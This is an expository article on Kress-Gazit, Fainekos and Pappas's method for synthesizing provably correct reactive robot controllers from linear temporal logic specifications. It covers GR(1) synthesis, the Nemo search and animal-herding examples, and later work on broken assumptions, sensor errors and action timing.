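# Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning: Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas on Synthesizing Robot Controllers

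## The problem, the robot model and the logic

Temporal-logic-based reactive mission and motion planning turns a written robot task into a controller that provably carries it out. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas described the method in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (IEEE Transactions on Robotics, December 2009). The user writes the task and the assumptions about the robot's surroundings in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states over time. An algorithm then either builds a controller that does the task in every environment meeting those assumptions or reports that no such controller exists.

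Robotics had long treated motion planning and task planning separately. Motion planning produces control laws that steer a robot from one configuration to another while respecting the limits on how it can move. *Hybrid Controllers for Path Planning* (Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, 2005) describes the classic motion planning problem as getting from an initial position to a goal position while staying within some region. Task planning looks for an order of coarse steps, such as "go to the kitchen", that reaches a more complicated goal.

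A user might tell a robot to "search these rooms, and when you find the object, stay and film it". A motion planner can drive the robot into any room on the list, but it cannot express the list, the condition or the requirement to stay. A task planner can order the visits, but it assumes that a step such as "go to room 5" succeeds, and leaves another program to determine whether the robot can get there without cutting through a forbidden corridor. A programmer can join the two layers by hand, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that hand-written code introduces its own bugs. They wanted a guarantee covering both layers, so that the robot's actual path satisfies the user's instruction.

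### From fixed tasks to reactive ones

A fixed task, such as "visit rooms 1 to 4 in any order", requires the same behaviour whatever happens around the robot. The robot only needs to sense its own location, and a planner can settle the whole route in advance. In a reactive task, what the robot should do depends on what it senses while running. If the robot has to film an object, for example, the object may be in room 1 today and room 8 tomorrow, or it may leave while the camera is on, so two correct runs can look completely different.

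A fixed task can be solved with a single path, but a reactive task requires a strategy, which is a rule for what the robot should do next, whatever its sensors detect. The strategy must work for every behavior of the environment that the assumptions allow.

Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas developed this work in stages, starting at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory. Kress-Gazit finished her doctorate at Penn in 2008 and has been at Cornell since 2009. She holds a named chair there in mechanical and aerospace engineering and works on automatically creating verifiable robot controllers, according to *Hadas Kress-Gazit*, a speaker's page from the Swedish university KTH. Fainekos also finished a Penn doctorate in 2008 and went on to Arizona State University. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Georgios Fainekos*, lists his present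 affiliation as Toyota's North American research arm. Pappas is a professor at Penn. The US National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2024 for work on safety-critical cyber-physical systems (physical machines under software control), according to Wojcik (2024) in *George Pappas Elected to the National Academy of Engineering*.

Their first paper on the subject, *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, 2005), dealt with fixed tasks. Lyons (2011) lays out its three steps in *KG 05Annotation*, a set of reading notes. Fainekos and his colleagues first cut the floor plan into triangles and recorded which ones are neighbours. They then used NuSMV, a model checker, to find a sequence of triangles that satisfies the task formula. Model checkers test whether a system can ever break a rule. The usual way to plan with one is to give it the claim that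 no route fulfils the task, so that the counterexample it returns is a route that does. Finally, a vector field in each triangle pushed the robot into the next one. They required a formal guarantee that if the discrete plan satisfies the formula, so does the continuous motion.

In December of the same year Fainekos and colleagues made such plans recoverable. They translated the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects infinite sequences, combined it with the map of triangles, and took the shortest route that the combination accepted. A supervising program tracked how much of the task the robot had completed, so a robot knocked off its route could get a new one without starting over. Their simulated robot had to visit four areas on a map of 98 triangles; the automaton had 16 states and the combined machine 1,569. They deliberately sampled the robot's position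 too rarely, which made the controller miss many crossings between triangles, but the robot still completed the tour by replanning. The paper describes this as planning against an adversary, but the adversary can only move the robot, finitely many times, to places that do not already violate the task. The robot's task does not depend on what it senses about the world.

In 2007, *Where's Waldo?*, by Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, added sensing by letting formulas refer to sensor readings. A user could now tell the robot to look for Waldo in regions 2 and 4, stay put if it found him, and otherwise keep looking. Searching for a single route doesn't work for such a task, so the paper used reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs a controller that satisfies a specification whatever the permitted environment does. To keep the computation tractable, it restricted LTL to a fragment named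 Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). The 2007 version had two obvious gaps. The robot could only move, and it read its sensors only on entering a region, so if Waldo appeared while it was halfway across, it would carry on to the next border before responding.

The 2009 article closed both gaps by allowing tasks to include actions besides motion, such as switching on a camera, and by letting the robot sense as it drives, so it can change course in the middle of a region. It also added more complex examples and a discussion of the framework's strengths, weaknesses and possible extensions. The running example became harder too. In 2007, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas assumed for simplicity that Waldo does not move once detected. Nemo, who replaced him in 2009, may disappear again, in which case the robot has to turn off its camera and resume the search.

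### The robot and its surroundings

Any proof about a robot is a proof about a model of one, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues chose about the simplest model available. The robot is a point on a flat floor plan, and the controller sets its velocity directly:

ṗ(t) = u(t), with p(t) ∈ P ⊆ ℝ² and u(t) ∈ U ⊆ ℝ²

Here p(t) is the robot's position at time t, ṗ(t) is its rate of change, P is the workspace, and u(t) is the control input, drawn from a set U of allowed velocities. In this model the robot is a point with no width, heading or momentum, so it can reverse direction instantly. Real motors supply forces, which change velocity only gradually. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, a companion paper on fixed tasks, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues warn that the velocity model becomes inadequate at high enough speeds. They handle a robot with momentum by making it track an imaginary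 velocity-controlled robot to within a known error.

The workspace P is a polygon, which the user or a program divides into finitely many cells P₁, …, Pₙ. The cells cover P without overlapping, and each is a convex polygon, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas also assume that the map is fully known, so the robot searches for Nemo in a workspace whose walls it already knows.

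An LTL formula cannot mention coordinates or camera images, so the model reduces all of this to propositions, statements that are true or false at each step:

- **Regions.** The proposition r₅ is true when the robot is in cell P₅. Because the cells do not overlap, exactly one region proposition is true at any time.
- **Actions.** Each action, such as filming, making a sound or transmitting a message, has a proposition that is true while the robot is performing it. The robot can switch any action on or off at any moment. If two actions are incompatible, the specification has to contain a rule to that effect, which comes either from the user or from a stored description of the robot.
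- **Sensors.** Each sensor has one proposition, for instance "the sensor detects Nemo". The environment decides whether it is true.

Yes-or-no sensors suit a thermometer with a threshold. With a camera, recognition software must decide whether Nemo is in view, and the controller receives only that decision, not how confident the software was. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas also assume that the decision is always correct, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research. The assumption is demanding for a vision system, and the method's guarantee depends on it.

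The user writes environment assumptions, rather than equations for Nemo's motion, to limit how the sensor propositions may behave. For example, the robot does not see Nemo at the start, and the sensor reading cannot change outside regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. Any environment that satisfies the assumptions is admissible, including one in which Nemo never appears. Let φₑ be the environment assumptions and φₛ the robot guarantees, which specify how the robot may move and what it must achieve. The problem is to construct, if possible, a single controller whose trajectories and actions satisfy φₛ in every admissible environment and from every permitted starting state, without advance information about which environment the robot will meet.

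### Linear temporal logic

LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary logical operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒). A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence σ, where σ(i) is the set of propositions true at step i. The sequence is infinite because the controller, in principle, runs forever. A step has no fixed duration, so an LTL formula can require one thing to happen after another but cannot specify how many seconds later.

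The grammar needs only two temporal operators, "next" (○) and "until" (U):

φ ::= π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ○φ | φ U φ

Any proposition π is a formula, and we can build further formulas by negating a formula, joining two with "or", or applying ○ or U. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is shorthand for True U φ. "Always φ", written □φ, is shorthand for ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

| Formula | True at step i when | Robot example |
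|---|---|---|
| ○φ (next) | φ is true at step i + 1 | ○camera: the camera is on at the next step |
| φ₁ U φ₂ (until) | φ₂ is true at some step k ≥ i, and φ₁ is true at every step from i up to but not including k | ¬r₇ U r₅: keep out of corridor 7 until you reach room 5 |
| □φ (always) | φ is true at step i and at every later step | □¬r₇: never be in corridor 7 |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ is true at step i or at some later step | ◇r₅: go to room 5 at some point |
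| □◇φ (infinitely often) | from every step onwards, φ is still true at some point | □◇r₅: never be finished with room 5 |

"Until" is stronger here than in everyday English because φ₂ must eventually happen. A robot that avoids corridor 7 forever but never reaches room 5 violates ¬r₇ U r₅. The formula □◇r₅ sets no limit on the time between visits to room 5, and a robot that stays there forever satisfies it, as does one that patrols and keeps returning.

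Larger tasks come from nesting and joining these pieces, and Fainekos and colleagues give patterns for the common ones. Coverage, visiting three rooms in any order, is ◇r₁ ∧ ◇r₂ ∧ ◇r₃. For sequencing, visiting them in the order 1, 2, 3, they use ◇(r₁ ∧ ◇(r₂ ∧ ◇r₃)). This formula only requires that visits in the right order occur somewhere in the run, so a robot that visits room 3 first and then visits 1, 2 and 3 also satisfies it. A user who wants to rule out the early visit to room 3 has to add something like ¬r₃ U r₂.

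The logic in the December 2005 paper had no "next" operator, and neither did that of the companion paper. Both interpret formulas over continuous trajectories, and a continuous trajectory has no next moment. Reactive tasks bring the operator back, because the user needs a way to tie a response to a reading. With *nemo* for the sensor proposition and *camera* for the action, the filming rule is

□(○nemo ⇒ ○camera)

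The formula means that at every step, if the robot sees Nemo at the next step, the camera is on at that same next step. Both halves have a ○ because the robot senses before it acts within each step, so its action can depend on the reading it has just taken.

### From formula to controller

The method produces a specification, then an automaton, and finally a hybrid controller. The specification is a single formula, φₑ ⇒ φₛ, which means that if the environment assumptions hold, then the robot guarantees hold. The synthesis algorithm uses this formula to compute the automaton, a finite-state machine that selects the robot's next region and actions from its current state and sensor values. If no such automaton exists, the algorithm reports that the specification is unrealizable, and the user has to change it. The hybrid controller combines the automaton, which has discrete states, with atomic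 controllers, which produce continuous motion. Each atomic controller is a control law that drives the robot from anywhere in one region into a chosen adjacent region without entering a third.

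## Writing the task and computing the automaton

The synthesis algorithm accepts only specifications of the form φₑ ⇒ φₛ in which each side consists of an initial condition, safety conditions and liveness conditions. A safety condition must hold at every step, and a liveness condition must hold infinitely often. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also restrict which propositions each part may mention. In the table, B stands for any combination of the listed propositions using "not", "and" and "or".

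| Part | Environment assumptions | Robot guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | B, over the sensor values at the start | B, over the robot's region and actions at the start |
| Safety | □B, over all current values and the next sensor values | □B, over all current values, the next sensor values and the robot's next region and actions |
| Liveness | □◇B, over current values | □◇B, over current values |

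The two safety entries differ because the robot senses before it acts, so the next reading cannot depend on an action the robot has not yet taken.

Some LTL formulas do not fit the restricted form. The usual example is ◇□φ, which means that φ becomes true at some unknown time and stays true. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives this as the pattern for stability or convergence, so a user might want it for a robot that must eventually settle somewhere. The restricted form can require φ to hold forever from right after a definite event, but not from an unspecified time.

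Kress-Gazit and colleagues thought the loss was small, mainly because this form could express most of the specifications they had encountered, directly or after some translation. A single visit to region 5, ◇r₅, needs translating because the form has no plain "eventually". The user can add a proposition *visited* that becomes true when the robot enters region 5 and stays true, and then require □◇visited. More formally, the form covers any implication between conjunctions of deterministic Büchi automata, in which each input leads to exactly one next state. No such automaton captures ◇□φ, since it would have to detect, when φ becomes true, that φ will never fail again. *Generalised Rabin(1) synthesis* (Ehlers, 2010) extended the approach to a wider class of conditions that includes ◇□φ.

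### The Nemo task in full

The Nemo floor plan has 12 regions, and the robot starts in region 1, 2 or 3 with its camera off. It has to search regions 1, 3, 5 and 8 for Nemo. When it sees him, it has to stop and film him for as long as he stays in view.

The environment side is short. The initial condition is ¬nemo, and the one safety assumption fixes the reading outside the search regions:

□((¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₅ ∧ ¬r₈) ⇒ (○nemo ⇔ nemo))

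Here ⇔ means "has the same truth value as". The liveness assumption is □◇True, which always holds and merely fills the slot.

Most of the robot's safety conditions describe the map. There is one movement rule per region, such as □(r₁ ⇒ (○r₁ ∨ ○r₉)), by which a robot in region 1 can stay there or move to region 9. A further rule makes exactly one region proposition true at each step. A program can generate all of these from the floor plan. The user then adds two rules for the task itself:

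□(○nemo ⇒ (the robot stays in its region ∧ ○camera))

□(¬○nemo ⇒ ¬○camera)

Finally, there is one liveness goal for each search region:

□◇(r₁ ∨ nemo) ∧ □◇(r₃ ∨ nemo) ∧ □◇(r₅ ∨ nemo) ∧ □◇(r₈ ∨ nemo)

Each goal needs the clause "or Nemo seen". If the first goal were just □◇r₁ and Nemo stayed in region 5 forever, the filming rule would keep the robot there and it could never return to region 1, so no controller could guarantee the task. With the clause, every step spent filming satisfies all four goals.

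The clause makes the formula slightly looser than the English version. If Nemo keeps vanishing and reappearing in region 5, all four goals hold infinitely often even if the robot never looks anywhere else. But his return isn't guaranteed, so the robot has to resume the search whenever he stays away.

A state of the system assigns true or false to every proposition. Twelve regions, one sensor and one camera make 14 propositions, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 assignments. Nearly all of them are impossible, because the robot must be in exactly one region. That rule leaves 12 × 2 × 2 = 48, and the other rules reduce these to 16. The camera is on exactly when the robot sees Nemo, so the sensor value determines the camera value. The robot also never sees Nemo outside the search regions, because it starts without seeing him, does not move while it sees him, and gets no new readings elsewhere. That leaves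 two states for each of the four search regions and one for each of the other eight.

### Synthesis as a game

Kress-Gazit and colleagues took their synthesis algorithm from Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar, who had published it in 2006 and shared their code. The three inventors later joined Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues to write the full journal account, *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011), which is aimed at digital circuits.

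The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. In each round the environment moves first, by choosing the next sensor values. The robot sees this choice and answers with its next region and actions. Livingston (2016), in *Incremental Control Synthesis for Robotics in the Presence of Temporal Logic Specifications*, explains how the specification turns into a game: the safety conditions become the rules for moving, and the liveness conditions become sets of states that the play must keep revisiting. A player with no legal move loses. If the play goes on forever, the robot wins when

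(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) ⇒ (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

where a₁, …, aₘ are the conditions in the liveness assumptions and g₁, …, gₙ are the robot's goals. This is the GR(1) formula proper. The robot can satisfy it by achieving all its goals forever. It also wins if some assumption stops coming true, even if the robot itself caused that, a loophole that matters when a specification is faulty.

Winning this game is slightly harder than satisfying φₑ ⇒ φₛ. Bloem and colleagues show the difference with one input x and one output y. The environment must keep x on and must make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and must have y off infinitely often. The system can satisfy the plain implication by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its own safety rule at every step, but x and y are never equal, so the assumptions fail and the implication holds. The game doesn't allow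 this strategy, because the system has to obey its safety conditions for as long as the environment obeys its own, and the algorithm reports that the specification is unrealizable. Bloem and colleagues prefer this answer because the user would want to know if the only way to meet a specification is to break a safety requirement.

### Computing the winning states

The algorithm works backwards from the goals, using one basic operation. For any set of states S, let Pre(S) be the set of states from which the robot can force the next state into S. In other words, for every sensor reading the environment may legally choose, the robot has a legal answer that lands in S. The winning states are then the largest sets Z₁, …, Zₙ that satisfy, for each goal j,

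Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (gⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ]

where Zₙ₊₁ means Z₁, and ⋁ᵢ joins the results for all the assumptions. The symbol μ means "start with the empty set and keep adding states until nothing changes", and ν means "start with all states and keep deleting until nothing changes". Both processes stop because there are finitely many states. A state gets into Zⱼ through one of the terms in the bracket:

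- gⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁): goal j is true now, and the robot can force its way to a state from which it can pursue the next goal.
- Pre(Y): the robot can force the play one round closer to goal j. Since Y grows from nothing, each state in it has a finite number of rounds to go, and the robot cannot put the goal off forever.
- ¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X): assumption i is false now, and the robot can keep the play where that remains so unless it gets closer to the goal instead. If the play stays there forever, the environment has broken its side of the bargain.

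The outermost computation starts with every state marked as winning. It then removes the states from which the robot cannot reach some goal and still be in a marked state afterwards. Each removal may cause other states to fail the same check, so the algorithm repeats it until no more states are removed.

In the Nemo task the only liveness assumption is True, which never fails, so the last term drops out and the remaining computation searches outwards from each goal. The goal "region 1 or Nemo seen" holds in five of the 16 states: the two for region 1, and the states for regions 3, 5 and 8 in which Nemo is in view. The first layer around these contains region 9, because the robot can drive from there into region 1 and the environment cannot change the reading on the way. The next layer contains region 12, which borders region 9, and the one after that contains region 2, whose only neighbour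 is region 12. A robot in region 2 can therefore reach the goal in three moves, going through regions 12 and 9 to region 1.

A search region without Nemo in view is different because the environment can choose whether he appears. Region 3 joins the layers as soon as one of its neighbours has joined, because the goal holds at once if Nemo appears, and otherwise the robot drives on to that neighbour. The algorithm builds such layers for all four goals. None of the 16 states drops out, so the robot can win from any permitted start.

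### Reading off the automaton

The layers also define the robot's moves. Bloem and colleagues add a counter that records which goal the robot is pursuing. While that goal is false, the robot moves to a state in a lower layer. When the goal comes true, the counter advances to the next one, returning to the first after the last. If the robot can get no closer because the environment has not met an assumption, it stays in the set X, where that assumption remains false. From region 2, the Nemo robot follows the layers for region 1 along 12, 9 and 1, then switches to the layers for region 3, and so on through the other goals. With 16 states and four goals, the automaton needs at most 64 states.

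Kress-Gazit and colleagues write the resulting automaton as a tuple (X, Y, Q, Q₀, δ, γ). X is the set of sensor propositions, Y is the set of robot propositions, Q is the set of states, and Q₀ is the set of possible initial states. The function δ takes a state and the sensor propositions currently true, and returns the possible next states. The function γ gives the robot propositions that are true in a state, such as "region 5, camera on". Following δ and reading γ at each step produces the robot's route and its camera commands.

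Other automata could also carry out the task. The extracted automaton always takes the route with the fewest transitions, which may not be the shortest in metres. When two routes tie, δ can include both. The automaton has no transitions for situations that the assumptions exclude, such as the robot suddenly detecting Nemo in region 9.

### What the computation costs

For full LTL, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ reaches a 309-digit value at n = 10. The classic method translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and then makes that automaton deterministic, and each step can cause an exponential increase in size. Bloem and colleagues recall that this complexity result discouraged many practitioners from trying synthesis on any system of serious size. GR(1) avoids both steps because its safety conditions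 already describe the moves of the game and its liveness conditions are already sets of states.

In 2009 Kress-Gazit and colleagues quoted a running time of O(N³), where N is the number of states. Bloem and colleagues give a better bound of O(nmN²) for n goals and m assumptions, and note that the earlier published analysis was too high. A straightforward program takes cubic effort because it restarts the inner computations each time. Reusing earlier approximations makes the effort quadratic. These bounds are on the number of symbolic steps, each of which handles a whole set of states, so they don't convert directly into seconds. N can double with each proposition the user adds.

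In the 2007 paper, Kress-Gazit and colleagues computed the automaton in 2 seconds for a nursery robot that checks on babies and fetches an adult when a baby cries (41 states). Computing it took 11 seconds for an aerial search robot (129 states) and a minute for the ground vehicle that goes to the people the aerial robot finds (282 states). By 2009, an ordinary desktop computer could compute an automaton with a few hundred states in a few seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour. This was more than fast enough for the Nemo task, and they expected to handle larger problems by storing the automaton symbolically and splitting tasks into levels.

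### A task that no controller can do

The largest single-robot example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues has 35 regions and a robot that herds animals. The robot has three sensors, which detect dogs, cats and mice, and three actions to attract them: showing a bone to the dogs, trailing yarn for the cats and playing a flute for the mice. It has to search the building and lead each animal to the meeting place for its species. With one proposition per region, the example would need 41 propositions, which have about 2.2 trillion possible assignments, so they encoded the region as a binary number, which takes only six propositions.

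Ten further rules restrict the herding. Some forbid combinations of animals or keep cats and mice out of certain regions, and others settle which animal takes priority. The first version of this list contained a mistake, which involved three of the rules:

- Rule 1: the robot cannot herd a dog and a cat at the same time.
- Rule 6: a robot that senses a dog has to begin herding it, except while busy with a cat.
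- Rule 9, as first written: a robot that senses a cat has to begin herding it, except while busy with a mouse.

Any two of rules 1, 6 and 9 are compatible, but all three conflict if a dog and a cat appear together while the robot is herding nothing. Rule 6 then requires the bone, rule 9 requires the yarn, and rule 1 forbids using both. The environment therefore has a legal move to which the robot has no legal response, so the specification is unrealizable and the algorithm produced no automaton. Kress-Gazit and colleagues added a second exception to rule 9, for when the robot senses a dog, and synthesis then succeeded.

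A programmer who had coded the original rules by hand might not have noticed the problem until a dog and a cat appeared together. The English list still contains a similar conflict. Rule 7 gives a dog priority over a cat, and rule 8 gives a cat priority over a mouse. If all three animals appear at once, the rules, read literally, require the robot to herd both the dog and the cat, which rule 1 forbids. Since the algorithm did produce an automaton, the formulas must have resolved this case in a way that the English list omits.

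## Running the automaton on a robot, and what is guaranteed

The automaton produces instructions such as "go to region 9, camera off", but a robot's motors need a velocity at every instant, which the atomic controllers supply.

### Atomic controllers

The automaton keeps track of the robot's region but not of its position inside the region, so an atomic controller has to work from any starting point. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used a 2003 design by David Conner, Alfred Rizzi and Howie Choset, which has three steps:

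1. Map the convex polygon onto a disk of radius 1. The edge that leads to the next region becomes an arc of the circle.
2. Solve Laplace's equation, ∂²V/∂x² + ∂²V/∂y² = 0, on the disk. The solution V is a potential, which we can picture as the height of a landscape that is low at the exit and high along the other walls.
3. Map the landscape back onto the polygon and drive the robot downhill.

Laplace's equation is useful here because its solutions have no hollows. The value of V at any point is the average of its values on a circle around that point, so no interior point can be lower than everything near it. On a disk the solution even has a simple formula. Take V = 0 on the exit arc and V = 1 on the rest of the circle. Then

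V = 1 + α/2π − θ/π

where α is the length of the exit arc and θ is the angle that the exit fills when seen from the robot's position. Driving downhill therefore means moving so that the exit fills more and more of the view. The robot cannot get stuck on the way, and it cannot hit another wall, because that would mean climbing back up to V = 1.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues require every atomic controller to have the bisimulation property, which means that it drives the robot to the chosen neighbouring region from anywhere in the current one. The robot can then carry out every move in the automaton, passing through only the two regions in that move. Its curved path therefore visits the same regions as the discrete plan, in the same order.

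### The execution loop

The robot starts in the region of one of the automaton's initial states, with that state's actions switched on. The hybrid controller then repeats these steps:

1. Read the sensors.
2. Use the readings and the current state to choose a successor state, and look up its region.
3. Apply the atomic controller that drives towards that region.
4. If the robot is now in that region, make the successor the current state and switch the actions to match it.
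5. If the robot is in neither the current region nor the next one, stop with an error.

The loop runs many times while the robot crosses a region, so the robot can change course partway through. If Nemo comes into view, the successor state is in the robot's current region, so the condition in step 4 already holds and the camera starts immediately.

Switching the camera off can take longer. When Nemo leaves, the successor state may be in a neighbouring region, and then the camera stays on until the robot gets there. Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge this kind of lag, which occurs because their automaton always picks the state that brings the robot closest to its goals. An automaton that could pause would avoid the lag, but they left that outside the scope of the article.

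### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee has four conditions:

- The specification φₑ ⇒ φₛ is realizable.
- The environment satisfies φₑ throughout the run.
- The sensors always report the true state of the world.
- The atomic controllers have the bisimulation property for this robot and this map.

If all four hold, the robot's trajectory and actions are guaranteed to satisfy φₛ from every permitted starting state.

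The last condition allows other kinds of robot. A car cannot move sideways, but a user can substitute atomic controllers designed for cars and keep the guarantee. The regions may also overlap, provided the user is careful when specifying areas to avoid. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had already used overlapping regions in 2007, for vehicles whose shape and steering limits matter.

The 2009 article illustrates the method with sample runs. In the herding run, the robot delivers a cat, then picks up a dog and a mouse together and drops the dog off first. These runs show how a synthesized controller behaves when the conditions hold, but they do not test whether those conditions hold on real hardware. Kress-Gazit and colleagues left experiments with different controllers and various robots to future work.

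### Two robots

Kress-Gazit and colleagues treat other robots as part of each robot's environment, so each member of a team gets its own formula and automaton. In their example, Robot 1 searches for Nemo as before while Robot 2 waits. When Robot 1 finds him, Robot 2 drives over and turns on a light. If Nemo disappears, Robot 2 turns the light off and stays where it is.

Robot 1 has four extra actions, which are messages announcing that Nemo is in region 1, 3, 5 or 8. Robot 2 treats these messages as sensor readings. Its formula assumes that there is no message at the start and never more than one at a time, and its goals are

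□◇(nemoInᵢ ⇒ rᵢ) for i = 1, 3, 5 and 8

Robot 1 satisfies both assumptions because it starts without seeing Nemo and can only be in one region at a time. Its automaton has as many states as in the single-robot task, and Robot 2's has 55. A joint automaton would have to track both positions, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 combinations before counting sensor values.

Because of this division, the robots cannot coordinate exact timing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues exclude tasks in which, for example, two robots must reach a room at the same moment. Each automaton changes state when its own robot crosses a border, so neither robot can control or predict when the other will arrive. The researchers expect such tasks might need a different approach.

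### Broken assumptions

A sighting of Nemo in region 9 leaves the automaton without a transition. If someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, it may be in neither of the regions that the loop allows for. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say that execution will most likely halt in such cases. Halting at least reveals the problem, but if a violation still leaves a transition available, the robot continues without any guarantee.

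Later work tried to keep the robot running. In 2014 Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu studied resilience to intermittent violations, in which an assumption fails occasionally but holds in between. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) considers the related problem of disturbances that the model leaves out. One of the analyses in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) lets a designer check beforehand how many violations a specification can tolerate.

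Also in 2014, Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit combined tolerance with repair. Their method searches in advance for a strategy that tolerates temporary violations of the assumptions. If the robot observes something that the assumptions exclude, the method relaxes them to allow the observation, and prompts the user for help if the new specification is unrealizable. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), Meng and Kress-Gazit replaced the request for help with an automatic search for new robot skills.

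Their program checks each safety assumption □ψ against the previous sensor values, the robot's actions and the new sensor values. If these violate the assumption, the program weakens the assumption to □(ψ ∨ *observed*), where *observed* describes what just happened, and synthesizes a new strategy from the current state. If no such strategy exists, the program looks for additional skills that would make the task possible, and a motion planner tries to implement them. If it finds no suitable skills, the program stops and informs the user.

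Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated this on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot had to take a cup to one table when it was empty and to another when it was full. Before it could pick up the full cup, it had to move a tall block out of the way. While it was reaching for the block, a stone that was assumed to stay put moved into the block's intended place. Relaxing that assumption took 0.4 seconds, finding a new skill (putting the block where the stone had been) took 16 seconds, and synthesizing the new strategy took 1.1 seconds. The robot recovered from two more violations in the same run.

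The method monitors only safety assumptions. A liveness assumption such as "the door opens again and again" is harder to monitor, because the door could still open later no matter how long it has been shut.

There is often more than one way to weaken a broken assumption, and the choice affects which guarantees can be kept. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, give the example of a hardware arbiter that shares a data bus between two devices. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, □a, but at some point it is inactive. An earlier repair method dropped this assumption, along with the rule that an inactive arbiter must not grant access. Weakening the assumption to □◇a, which means that the arbiter always becomes active again eventually, keeps every guarantee.

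Georgescu and colleagues developed a learning algorithm that searches for such alternatives. In their five case studies, it found alternatives that kept all the original guarantees. But □◇a is still an assumption about the environment, and seeing the arbiter inactive once is no evidence that it will recover.

### Sensor errors

Meng and Kress-Gazit tracked the robot and the objects with a motion capture system, and a person entered the state of the cup on a keyboard. Their demonstration tested broken assumptions with almost perfect sensing. A robot that relies on its own camera will sometimes miss Nemo or mistake something else for him. Even a low error rate can make a mistake likely over a long task. If a detector is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct readings in a row is only about 37%.

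Johnson and Kress-Gazit dropped the assumption of perfect sensing in *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (2011). They distinguished between the event the user cares about, such as Nemo being in the room, and the sensor's report of it, which the automaton responds to. They combined the synthesized controller with probabilistic models of the environment and the sensor errors to calculate the probability that the robot's behaviour satisfies the specification. They could also leave quantities such as error rates as variables, so that a designer can work out how accurate a sensor has to be.

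In *Analyzing and revising synthesized controllers for robots with sensing and actuation errors* (2015), Johnson and Kress-Gazit also accounted for errors in the robot's actions and generated suggestions for improving its behaviour. Their approach replaces the original guarantee with a probability, which is only as accurate as the error models used to calculate it.

### Actions that take time

The 2009 loop moves the robot first and switches the other actions when it enters the new region. A robot that sees a person halfway across a room may therefore not turn on its camera until it reaches the next room. Starting the camera and the motors together removes the delay, but the camera is then on while the robot is still in the old room, a combination that may not appear anywhere in the automaton. If the user has forbidden filming in that room, the robot breaks the rule.

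Raman, Piterman and colleagues showed in *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control* (2015) that timing can also prevent a robot from finishing its task. Their robot has to reach a goal through a building where, at three points, it can choose between two rooms. A stop sign can close either room of a pair, but never both at once. The 2009 method finds a controller because in the synthesis game the robot enters the open room before the sign can move again. In a real building, the sign may move while the robot is still driving. The robot then turns towards the other room, the sign moves again, and the robot may never get past the first pair. This can happen even when the environment obeys every written assumption, because it changes faster than the game allows.

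Raman and colleagues compared the 2009 approach with two alternatives on this example:

| Approach | Timing assumption | Synthesis time | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 method | All actions except motion are instantaneous | 0.12 s | 98 |
| Fast and slow actions | Actions have two speeds, and the environment stays constant during a move | 0.14 s | 98 |
| Sensed completion | Actions may take any finite time | 2.18 s | 552 |

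In the fast-and-slow approach, the robot starts all actions together, and the synthesis step checks that the state in between is safe. The robot ignores new sensor readings until the move is over, so it could drive into a room where a stop sign has just appeared.

With sensed completion, the robot decides only when to start an action. The environment controls how long the action takes, and a sensor proposition indicates when it has finished. Under a liveness assumption, every action eventually finishes unless the robot cancels it. Synthesis now correctly finds the stop-sign task unrealizable, because a sign that keeps moving can defeat any strategy. Raman and colleagues made the task realizable by assuming that no sign appears in a room while the robot is in it or driving towards it. The drawback of the extra propositions is that each action can double the number of states.

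### Robots that cannot stop

The region map always lets the robot stay in its current region, but a heavy or fast robot may be unable to stop before the next border. One response is to keep the automaton and design better continuous controllers for it, as DeCastro and Kress-Gazit did for robots with nonlinear dynamics. The other is to include the dynamics in the synthesis game, as in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014).

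They divided the robot's possible positions and headings into a fine grid. A command may take the robot to one of several cells, so they added to the game a move in which the environment chooses the cell. If the robot cannot win, the program computes a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment defeats the robot. The program then proposes changes to the specification that rule out the counterstrategy.

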